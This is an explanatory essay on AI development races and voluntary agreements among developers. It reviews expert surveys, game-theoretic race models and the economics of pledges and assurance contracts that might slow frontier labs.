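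Working alongside many agents also changes what people do. At Anthropic in August 2026, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Wilmers and colleagues found that output rose as employees adopted the new tools, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so employees began building tools to monitor the agents instead. Human judgement is still valuable there, and hiring managers increasingly look for it. But companies want to remove bottlenecks, and Anthropic could remove this one by either hiring more people or checking less.

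An agreement to keep people involved would cost firms least where people still improve the work. Where they don't, each firm would be paying staff who add nothing to its product. It would need another reason to do so, such as concern for the staff or the lost spending that *The AI Layoff Trap* describes.

### Separating competition from profit

That model also shows why figures on automation can't measure the effect of competition. Usage data from its seven competing firms would show that they automate 65% of their tasks, but not that a monopolist would still automate 35%.

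To separate the effect of competition from that of cost savings, researchers would need to compare firms that face the same wages and AI prices but have different numbers of competitors. None of the surveys or usage reports does this. They are consistent with a race towards substitution and with the bias towards imitating people that Brynjolfsson describes in *The Turing Trap*, but equally with firms automating whatever is cheaper to automate. An agreement among competitors could remove only the automation that competition causes, unless its members were also willing to give up profits they would have made without rivals.

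### What experts expect

Direct evidence on the race between developers is even scarcer, so researchers have turned to expert opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. The study recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. It covered 24 risks over the next five years. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses).

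One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning that a race among developers or states leads them to release unsafe systems. Of the 272 experts, the 68 who claimed expertise in this subject rated its severity at 3.49 out of 5 on average if companies and governments carried on as usual. That tied it for the highest rating with dangerous AI capabilities and with AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. The same 68 gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe. When the whole panel picked the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics did not make the top five.

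The experts also considered a scenario in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics then fell to 7%, one of the largest drops for any risk, though risks that start high have more room to fall. The scenario includes action by governments and leaves the efforts undefined, so the lower estimate does not show confidence in voluntary restraint. The experts were not asked which measures would work.

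One anonymous panellist thought there were "very easy things industry can do to cool race dynamics". Developers could form a mutual insurance company, owned by the firms it insured, to set minimum safety standards and police each other. The panellist thought this would take only a little coordination, perhaps with some government encouragement, but was less sure about rivalry between countries. Another panellist expected competition to push firms into releasing models even when they knew serious harm was likely. Saeri and colleagues conclude that voluntary action by developers is not enough, but they base this on the companies' incentives, and the panel did not vote on it. Only nine of the experts worked at a frontier AI company, so few could speak from direct experience of the race.

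The panel was less hopeful about inequality and unemployment, the risk most closely related to the direction of AI. Even with pragmatic efforts, the experts gave it an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe, higher than for competitive dynamics. The definition of catastrophe may explain some of that difference. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, the losses would reach the $100 billion threshold, even in a future that went well for most people.

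## Game models of the race between developers

Unlike usage data, a game model can show how firms would behave if they had fewer rivals, because a modeler can remove a rival and change nothing else. In the older models of the AI race, developers skimp on safety even when disaster is likely. In some of the 2026 models, a selfish developer sometimes holds back. The results depend mainly on how bad a disaster would be for the developer that caused it, and on whether developers can respond to each other during the race.

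### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

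Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then also just under s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is not worthwhile if s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. In equilibrium, the leader's safety is Δ/e, or 1 if its lead is larger than e.

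With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety. Extra teams raise the danger because they shrink the lead. With n teams, the average gap between the best two is μ/(n + 1), so if μ is 2, the gap falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five.

The table shows the chance of disaster when μ = 2, based on the paper's formulas. At this value, the range of capabilities is twice the advantage a team gains by dropping all its precautions.

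| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities usually adds to the danger because teams can use it to decide when to take risks. A team that knows it is weak may take risks because it has little chance of winning safely, and a team that knows its rival is close may do so because it can win by cutting slightly more corners. But if μ and e are both 0.5, the danger with two teams is lower when all capabilities are public (67%) than when each team knows only its own (78%). Extra teams can also lower the danger slightly if capability is very important and each team knows only its own, because then only weak teams take risks,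 and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

### What rivals know about each other

In Armstrong's model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. A higher score improves a state's odds by an amount that depends on m, the decisiveness of the race. At m = 6, a state whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65% of the time. As m grows, luck matters less and the results approach Armstrong's.

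Public knowledge of capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how much luck affects who wins. In one set of calculations, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m, which reflects how reliably the more capable state wins, is above 6, but safer when m is below 6. States compete less when they learn that they are far apart in capability, but cut corners on safety when they learn that they are level. Level states cut fewer corners if a small lead does not guarantee victory.

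Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two Cold War races. In 1957, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented that race. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, publicly showed that the two countries were close, and the United States sped up. These cases show how the mechanism might work but don't test it, because the researchers picked them to illustrate the model.

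The same model also allows for accidents caused by the loser, which are plausible in AI because a developer in second place can also release a dangerous model. If winner and loser contribute equally to the risk and enmity is 0.9, states that know nothing about capabilities choose up to 45% less safety than when only the winner's precautions count. Part of what a state spends on safety then only makes its rival's victory safer.

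### When competition selects recklessness

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race over many rounds. In each round, a developer plays safe, which costs c, or unsafe, which costs nothing and is s times as fast. Two developers share a market worth b per round in proportion to their speeds. A follow-up, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), gives the payoffs in their simplest form. Each cell in the table is the payoff to the developer named on the left.

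| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| Unsafe | sb/(s + 1) | b/2 |

With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, a safe developer earns 1 per round against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe developer earns 2.4 and 2. Unsafe play earns more in any one round, whatever the rival does. The case for safety is that a developer that always plays unsafe has a probability p of losing everything it has earned in a disaster.

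The first developer to complete W rounds of safe-speed work also wins a prize B, and developers that finish together share it. An unsafe developer needs only W/s rounds, so it always beats a safe one. If the race is short, the prize matters far more than the market. In one of the paper's examples, the prize is 10,000 and the race takes 100 rounds, so the prize is worth 100 per round against a market worth 4. The payoffs are then roughly as follows, measured in units of B/W:

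| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe | (1 − p)s | (1 − p)s/2 |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if 1/2 > (1 − p)s/2, which means p > 1 − 1/s. But developers in this model copy whoever is earning more, so the behavior that spreads is not always best for all of them. In a large population, safety has the advantage if it earns more than unsafe behavior against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. This requires 1/2 + 0 > (1 − p)s + (1 − p)s/2, which means p > 1 − 1/(3s).

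For s = 1.5, these limits are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers would all be better off if everyone played safe, but competition favors recklessness. Below 33%, speed is worth the risk even for the group, and above 78%, safe behavior spreads without intervention. With five developers, the lower limit stays at 33% but the upper one rises to 94%, because one reckless developer can take the prize from all the others.

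Between 33% and 78%, the game can be either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. At 60%, a lone unsafe developer gets 0.6, more than the 0.5 it would get if both played safe, so an agreement needs penalties. Above 67%, a lone unsafe developer gets less than 0.5, and safety is stable once everyone has adopted it. Developers might then need only assurance that the others will play safe too.

Han and colleagues treat 33% as the point where society starts to prefer safety, but they measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff. Counting the harm to everyone else would lower that point and widen the range in which competition leads developers to neglect safety when society would prefer it.

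Retaliation does not help in a short race. A developer that starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move speeds up too late to catch up. In a very long race, income from the market matters more than the prize, and this copying strategy can do well. Competition may then make developers too cautious. For example, with b = 4, c = 1 and no detection of unsafe play, copying beats recklessness once the risk passes 25%, but playing safe benefits developers as a group only when the risk is above 50%.

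Safe developers have more influence if they can slow a reckless rival, for instance by refusing to share research or staff. In the 2020 follow-up's model, punishing a rival this way slows the punisher just as much. Even so, if the punishment stops the rival altogether and the prize is large, safety has the advantage throughout the range where competition would otherwise favor recklessness.

The models so far assume that any developer is equally likely to compete with any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places up to about a thousand developers on a network. A regular grid, where each developer has four rivals, barely changes the results. If a few hubs compete with many others, recklessness becomes less common but does not disappear, and when a few of the hubs always play safe, many other developers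 follow them. The effect of hubs largely vanishes if the researchers divide each developer's earnings by its number of rivals, so it depends on well-connected developers earning more in total. The hub results also probably don't apply well to the frontier, where a handful of companies all compete with each other.

### When restraint is in each side's interest

In Armstrong's model at full enmity, and in Han's short race, disaster is no worse for a developer than losing, so a developer that expects to lose has little reason to be careful. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states race to build superintelligence, and disaster can be much worse than losing. A safe win is worth 1, losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − W, and catastrophe is worth −C to both states. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing catastrophe, while one that pauses is slower but completely safe.

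Let q be the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and let R be the factor by which racing multiplies a state's odds when its rival pauses. If the rival pauses, it is best to pause too once

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − 1/R) × q − 1.

If the rival races, it is best to pause only once

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (R − 1) × q − 1.

The table covers one of the paper's cases, in which the loser gets nothing (W = 1) and racing multiplies the odds by about 4.5.

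| Leader's chance of winning if both do the same | Only a race is stable | Leader pauses, laggard races | A race and a joint pause are both stable | Only a joint pause is stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (level) | C below 1.6 | never | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | never | 2.8 to 4.3 | above 4.3 |
| 88% | C below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | never | above 3.6 |

When two states are evenly matched, a moratorium is each one's best choice, whatever the other does, if a catastrophe is at least about nine times as bad as a safe win is good. If that ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state would pause only if it expected the other to. These two thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser still gets 0.3 of the value of a safe win, and to about 0.7 and 1.8 if racing only doubles a state's odds of winning.

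A modest lead makes a joint pause harder to start, because the laggard has more to gain by racing past a rival that has stopped. But it also makes the leader easier to persuade, and if C is large enough, the leader stops regardless and the laggard follows.

The case for a moratorium depends on generous assumptions. In the model, two states that pause still get superintelligence safely and lose nothing from the delay. They also choose only once, so the model does not show whether a pause would last. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments see the danger as increasingly serious, and cite open letters, polls and new safety institutes. These are signs of concern, but they don't show that any government thinks catastrophe is several times as bad as supremacy is good.

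*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that because both sides suffer the catastrophe, the harm cancels out when each decides whether to move or wait, leaving only the fear of coming second. But the harm cancels out only if a side's choice does not affect how likely the catastrophe is. In the moratorium model, pausing makes catastrophe less likely, so the harm still counts in favour of pausing.

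Companies that care only about their shareholders might also restrain themselves. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Progress at top speed raises a firm's own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β.

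When two firms both race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than when both keep pace with safety. If the risk of disaster is lower than this difference, they race. If it is higher, both would rather keep pace with safety, but each may still race if it expects the other to. A firm that slows down alone gives up growth of (1 − g)α, so permanent racing by both remains an equilibrium unless the risk exceeds that amount.

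Suppose progress at top speed raises a firm's own profit by 30% a year and lowers its rival's by 20%, and safety advances half as fast. If the risk is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety, the two limits on that risk are 5% and 15% a year. At risks between these limits, the firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either breaks away.

This threat works only if firms find out soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay before a firm's internal progress becomes visible. In the same example, with future profits discounted at 15% a year, pacing survives a delay of up to one year if the risk is 6%, and nearly six years if it is 10%. (The figures are invented, so what matters is how sharply the tolerable delay varies with the risk.)

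Developers who disclosed their progress without agreeing on any restraint could make the race more dangerous, as in Armstrong's model, particularly if they turned out to be equally advanced. But developers who are trying to keep an agreement need to see each other's progress.

### How much of the pressure comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much each incentive contributes to the speed of three competing labs. The race runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the prize is commercial leadership, and a catastrophe at one lab wipes out the value of all three. Each lab therefore counts only a third of the danger it creates but keeps the full benefit of a better chance at the prize.

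A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger enough. If a common rule bound all three labs, a 0.25-percentage-point reduction in cumulative hazard would be enough, since the only drawback would be waiting longer for profits. A racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3 points, of which 0.25 come from waiting, 0.5 from ignoring the danger to the other labs, and 7.5 from the prize. The table shows the results for different versions of the race.

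| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs race, but a head start matters half as much | 29 months | 49% |
| Common rule that may add at most a year | 30 months | 47% |
| Three separate labs, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

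These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the importance of a head start at the level that would make labs race this fast. The large role of the prize therefore follows partly from these assumptions. It also depends on the order in which the factors are changed. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If each lab first has to count all the danger from its own research, the risk falls to 33%, and the prize accounts for only 39% of the gap.

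In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to follow the common rule would fail, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. But the labs choose one level of research for the whole period, so none can retaliate against a lab that breaks the pledge. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can retaliate, which is a large part of why they can keep an agreement.

Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if each published all its capability research immediately. No lab could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its work added. In practice, labs would be tempted to delay publication or keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

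### The quantities that decide the outcome

Whether developers would restrain themselves depends first on how much they think they would lose in a disaster. A company that cares only about profit can lose no more than its future profits, however many people the disaster harms. If its leaders also care about those people, restraint becomes easier to sustain, so we would learn more from surveying company leaders than from polling the public.

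The size of the prize for coming first also matters, and nobody has measured it well. Researchers could test it by tracking how quickly customers leave a developer after a rival overtakes it. If customers switch easily, coming first is worth less and developers have less reason to rush. The length of the lead is easier to estimate, but its effect differs between models. A longer lead makes the leader in Armstrong's model safer, while even a modest lead can prevent the joint pause that Roussel and colleagues describe. Any agreement is weaker if a developer can build a lead in secret.

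The models also simplify by treating each developer as a single decision-maker, with no disputes between its managers, investors and staff. Most of the models assume that work on safety only slows development, although research that makes AI more reliable may also make it more useful.

In all of these models, developers choose how fast or how carefully to build, but not whether their products replace people or assist them, and workers' wages do not appear in anyone's payoff. An agreement on pace could even speed up replacement. In Gan's example, a racing lab uses half of its computing power for capability research and 5% for safety, which leaves 45% for customers. Under the common rule, capability research falls to 0.06%, which leaves almost 95% for customers. This would roughly double the share of computing power available to run existing AI models, including for employers who want them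 to do their employees' work.

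## Theory of agreements that nobody is forced to join

A voluntary agreement can restrain a race only if its members keep their word and enough of the racers join. Economists studied both problems long before anyone raised them about AI. In their models, a few developers can often keep a promise to each other, but getting all of them to make it is harder.

### Keeping a promise

In the prisoner's dilemma between developers A and B, each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and a developer that races alone gets 5. If they play once, both race. If they play repeatedly, they could each follow the strategy game theorists call Grim, which is to hold back until the other races and then race forever.

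A developer that cheats gains 2 at once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). Whether the gain outweighs the losses depends on δ, the weight the developer gives to the next round compared with this one. A weight of 0.9 means a payoff of 10 next round is worth 9 now. Keeping the promise is at least as good as breaking it if δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), which is 0.5.

The developers need more patience if cheating takes time to discover. A developer that can race unseen for two rounds collects the payoff of 5 twice before the punishment starts, so the condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.5, or a weight of at least about 0.71. With four unseen rounds, the minimum weight rises to about 0.84.

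The weight also depends on how likely a next round is. Suppose a developer would give a guaranteed payoff next round a weight of 0.9, but thinks there is a 50% chance that by then somebody will have built AI so powerful that the competition is over. The weight falls to 0.45, and the developer does better by breaking its promise now.

Retaliation deters cheating even less if a cheater can win outright before its rival can respond. Suppose a lone racer has a probability w of doing so, and a winner keeps getting 5 in every later round. The condition is then δ(1 − w) ≥ 0.5. If w is 25%, the weight must be at least 0.67, and if w is 50%, no developer is patient enough. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) likewise argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that very rapid progress may turn responsible development into something closer to a game that companies play only once.

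Grim's threat is also hard to believe. Once the punishment starts, both developers get 1 forever, although they could forgive each other and go back to 3. A developer that expects forgiveness has less to fear from cheating. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, therefore studies a milder strategy called Getting-Even, in which the cheat has to hold back alone for as many rounds as it cheated. The other developer gets 5 in those rounds, so it has no reason to forgive the cheat early. With the payoffs above, a developer that cheats for one round gains 2 now and loses 3 next round, so the weight must be at least two thirds, which requires more patient developers than Grim does.

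### The freedom to stay away

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) makes the classic case for private bargaining. In one example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbour's land, where the third steer in the herd destroys $3 of crops a year. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, he keeps the third steer only if it is worth more than $3 a year to him. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 a year to give the steer up, so he still keeps it only if it is worth more than that, and the herd is the same size under either law, though who pays differs.

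Later economists generalised this into the Coase theorem, which holds that voluntary bargaining leads to an efficient outcome if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing. Economists still disagree about what the theorem means, and some accept versions that others consider demonstrably false (Medema, 2020). Coase himself called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption", because people have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone obeys it. For factory smoke that harms a vast number of people, he discussed direct government regulation as an alternative.

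Five frontier developers could bear those costs. But the millions of people whom an AI disaster might harm have no practical way to meet the developers and pay them to slow down. A bargain among the developers would therefore deal mainly with the harm they do to each other.

Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, raise a problem that remains even when bargaining costs are low. If a deal is voluntary, each party first decides whether to take part, and only those who do can bargain. Anyone who stays out may enjoy the results without paying. In their model, the outcome can range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient, and very small costs of making the deal are enough to undermine the efficient outcome. They also outline "a kind of coercion" that would restore efficiency.

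Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, find that the problem can survive even when owners can keep others from using a good. This answers an objection that a defender of Coase could raise, that the earlier example is unfair because it concerns goods that nobody can stop others from using. In Ellingsen and Paltseva's example, two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the good cable together, each gains 8. If family A refuses to take part and asks for access later, family B buys the poor cable and sells A access for 10. A then gains 10 rather than 8, and B gains 5.

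| | B takes part | B stays away |
|---|---|---|
| A takes part | 8, 8 | 5, 10 |
| A stays away | 10, 5 | 0, 0 |

Each family would like the other to go first. Developers that planned a shared centre for testing dangerous models could have the same problem, since each might prefer to let the others build it and then buy access. The centre would then open with fewer members and a smaller budget than they all wanted.

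The number of parties also matters. In a later model, from Paltseva and Ellingsen's *Confining the Coase Theorem*, two parties reach an efficient deal even if both are free to stay away, but three or more may not. People may also be more willing to take part than the theory assumes. *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (Hong and Lim, 2016) found in the laboratory that the freedom to stay away did less damage than Dixit and Olson predicted.

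### How many would join

In a ten-party example of Barrett's model, each party that holds back loses 10 units and provides 4 to every party, including itself. No party would hold back alone, because it would lose 10 units and gain only 4. If all ten held back, each would lose 10 and gain 40, a net gain of 30.

Suppose there are ten parties, and each one that holds back gives up 10 and provides a benefit of 4 to every party, including itself. The parties that join an agreement decide together, and hold back only if that makes them better off. Two members would each give up 10 and receive 8, so they wouldn't hold back. Three would each receive 12 and gain 2. A fourth party would gain 6 by joining but 12 by staying out, so it stays out. None of the three wants to leave, because the other two would then stop holding back and the leaver would get nothing. The agreement therefore settles at three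 members, the smallest whole number above 10/4. The three gain 2 each and the seven outsiders gain 12 each, for a total of 90. If all ten joined, they would gain 300 in total.

The table applies the same reasoning to five frontier developers. Restraint still costs 10, but its benefit to each developer varies.

| Benefit to each developer when one holds back | Gain per developer if all five hold back | Number that join | Gain per member | Gain per outsider |
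|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 2.2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | no outsiders |

With four developers, a benefit of 4 again brings in only three, while a benefit of 3 brings in all four, and each gains 2. Having few frontier developers therefore doesn't guarantee that all of them will join. Barrett finds that everyone joins only when the total gain from cooperation is small. When restraint is very valuable, some developers stay out because they know a few members will carry on without them.

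In the example above, no more parties would join even if every member were certain to keep its word. The worst a cheating member can do is behave as if it had left, so any threat that stops members from leaving also stops them from cheating. Barrett notes that companies, unlike states, can sign contracts that courts will enforce, provided their cooperation is legal. But a contract doesn't bind a developer that declines to sign it.

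Barrett's model assumes that each party's restraint adds the same benefit, which may be wrong for AI. If a single reckless developer can cause a disaster that harms everyone, restraint by four out of five may achieve very little. In the extreme case, known as a stag hunt, each developer gives up 10 by holding back and gets 20 in return only if all five do so. A developer that left would get nothing instead of a net gain of 10, so an agreement among all five would hold once they had made it. But if the danger rises gradually with the total amount of racing, or if an outsider can use the others' restraint to take the lead, free-riding is at least as tempting as in Barrett's model.

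An agreement could also give its members something that outsiders can't have. Barrett credits the success of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, partly to restrictions on trade with countries that stayed out. Developers might share safety research or testing tools only with members. But they would have to resist selling access later, or outsiders would wait for it, like family A.

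### A pledge with a penalty

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, model an AI agreement directly. They start from the short race in which a safe developer is slower than an unsafe one, and add a pledge. Before two developers race, each can offer to play safe throughout. The pledge takes effect only if both offer, and a developer that then plays unsafe accepts a penalty that slows it down. A developer that refuses to pledge can play unsafe without penalty. The model has five strategies:

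| Strategy | Before the race | During the race |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Offers to pledge | Safe if both pledged, otherwise unsafe; punishes cheats |
| Pledge-keeper | Offers to pledge | Safe if both pledged, otherwise unsafe; never punishes |
| Cheat | Offers to pledge | Always unsafe |
| Open racer | Refuses | Always unsafe |
| Unpledged safe developer | Refuses | Always safe |

A rough calculation from the model's payoffs shows why the pledge works. Suppose an unsafe developer is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one and has a 60% chance of losing everything in a disaster. Ignoring minor costs, two safe developers get 0.5 each and two unsafe ones get 0.3 each. When an enforcer meets an open racer, the enforcer plays unsafe too, so both get 0.3 and the racer has no slower rival to exploit. When two enforcers meet, they get 0.5 each. Enforcers do better on average, so other developers copy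 them. If the chance of disaster is only 20%, two unsafe developers get 0.6 each, and open racing spreads instead.

A pledge moves the switch from 78% to 33%, where the developers as a group start to prefer safety.

Blanket punishment, which penalises unsafe play whether or not a developer has pledged, does worse both above and below the 33% line. If punishment is effective and burdens the punisher little, it suppresses unsafe play even at low risk, when all the developers would gain from speed. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. If punishment burdens the punisher heavily, much of the unsafe play remains at moderate risk. A regulator could avoid both errors by punishing only when the risk is high enough, but it would need to know the risk in advance. A pledge system relies on the developers' own choices instead of that estimate.

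When the rivals punish each other, the outcome depends on how much punishing slows the punisher. In one case, the penalty takes 1 off the cheat's speed and 0.3 off the punisher's, so the cheat drops to 0.5 and the punisher to 0.7. In another, it takes 1 off both, so the punisher stops completely while the cheat keeps moving at 0.5, and some cheats survive. An outside institution, such as the European Union or the United Nations, could impose the penalty without slowing the honest developer. Han and colleagues find that this produces similar results, though a smaller penalty is less effective at moderate risk. In *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, an overview of this line of work, Han (2022) reports that pledges lead to more cooperation than punishment alone when the benefit justifies the burden of arranging them, especially if the parties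 share that burden.

The model's main weakness is that developers pledge in pairs. An enforcer in the model can be safe with one rival and reckless with the next, but a company can't vary how carefully it trains the same AI depending on the competitor. If one developer out of five refuses, the other four must either all race or all accept being slower than the fifth. Han and colleagues expect qualitatively the same results for larger groups but leave group pledges to future work. Barrett's model is a reason for more caution, because full cooperation in it is always possible between two parties but often fails with more.

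The model covers only the developers' payoffs, so "over-regulation" can include stopping a developer that runs a 30% risk of disaster. Everyone else might want that developer stopped, but a voluntary pledge does not stop it.

### Is a binding pledge still voluntary?

Han and colleagues' pledge is non-coercive. A developer that refuses it has to compete with rivals that also race, but it would face the same competition without the pledge. The pledge would still be non-coercive if the European Union punished violations, as long as only developers that signed could be punished.

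How well an agreement works depends partly on its rules for leaving. A member that can quit at any moment can avoid the penalty by resigning the day before it starts to race. But if members can never quit, today's managers bind their successors, who may see the risks differently. A notice period would be a reasonable compromise, provided it was longer than a developer would need to build a useful lead in secret.

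Pressure on outsiders is harder to defend as voluntary. Members that keep their joint research to themselves are only choosing whom to work with. But if they persuade a chip supplier to cut off a developer that won't join, they impose a penalty the developer never agreed to. The same is true of trade restrictions against countries outside a treaty. An agreement that must not coerce anyone therefore can't use several of the remedies for free-riding in this literature, including the one Dixit and Olson outline.

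### Pledges that wait for others

A conditional pledge works differently, by removing the risk of going first. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, explains this with a town that needs a dike to stop a flood. These are the payoffs for one resident:

| | The others don't help | The others help |
|---|---|---|
| The resident doesn't help | 0 | 950 |
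| The resident helps | −100 | 900 |

The resident has two reasons not to help. If the others stay home, her work is wasted, and if they turn up, they can manage without her. The mayor can remove the first reason by announcing that work will start only if enough people volunteer, which changes the −100 to 0. He can remove the second by announcing that work will start only if everyone in town signs, which changes the 950 to 0, because the town gets no dike without her. She should now sign if she expects the others to. But if she thinks that even one person will refuse, she has no reason to sign, and everyone else can reason the same way.

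Tabarrok's solution is the dominant assurance contract, which pays a bonus to everyone who signed if the plan fails. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives an example in which a person pays $80 towards something worth $100 to her. Suppose the bonus is $5 and the plan needs everyone to sign. If she signs, she gains $20 if the others sign and $5 if they don't. If she refuses, she gets nothing either way. Signing is her best choice whatever she expects the others to do, so everyone signs and the organiser never pays the bonus. Tabarrok and colleagues have since tested such contracts in the laboratory, and he reports that they work in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026).

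The contract is less reliable if the organiser doesn't know how much people value the result. In one of Tabarrok's examples, where values are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, an organiser who maximises profit should expect to succeed only half the time.

A foundation could make a similar offer to frontier developers, promising to pay each one that signs a pacing agreement $50 million if fewer than five sign. This could help developers that want to slow down together but doubt that the others will. It wouldn't persuade a developer that expects to lose by pacing, though such a developer might sign for the money if it was sure that another would refuse. Tabarrok shows that when success would leave the signers worse off, the contract ends up one signature short and the organiser has to pay everyone who signed. Pacing also differs from paying for a dike, which takes one decision. Developers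 would have to keep pacing for years after signing, and the bonus gives them no reason to do so.

In May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed a conditional pledge for lab employees. Each researcher would promise to stop advancing AI models for some number of months if enough researchers at every frontier lab promised the same. The suggested labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signers could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would show how many had signed at each lab, without naming the labs, and would keep the signers' names secret unless the pledge took effect.

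Requiring signatures from every lab sensibly addresses the fear of handing rivals a lead, but it also gives the staff of each lab a veto. The proposal acknowledges that researchers in China may face consequences beyond losing their jobs. In the United States, researchers on work visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they were fired. The organisers would also have to confirm that each signatory worked at a lab without alerting the lab, and the proposal offers no risk-free way to do that.

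Researchers may back out when the pledge takes effect. Each then knows that hundreds of colleagues are about to stop, that one more will make little difference, and that staying at work is safer for her career. This is the resident's second reason not to help with the dike. The mayor removed it by making each signature necessary, but that isn't possible with a walkout once the number of signatures is well past the threshold. The only penalty for a researcher who backs out is that colleagues will see her name. That may be enough among people who know each other, but nobody has tried it.

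### Conditions that make cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues list five factors that help companies cooperate on responsible development. Four of them correspond to the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma between A and B, so we can see how much each one helps. The last column gives the smallest weight on the next round at which Grim sustains restraint.

| Factor | Example | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|
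| Starting point | | 0.50 |
| Shared upside: cooperation pays well | Joint restraint pays 4, not 3 | 0.25 |
| Low advantage: cheating gains little | Racing alone pays 4, not 5 | 0.33 |
| Shared downside: a race is bad for all | Joint racing pays 0, not 1 | 0.40 |
| Low exposure: being cheated costs little | Restraint alone pays 0.5, not 0 | 0.50 |

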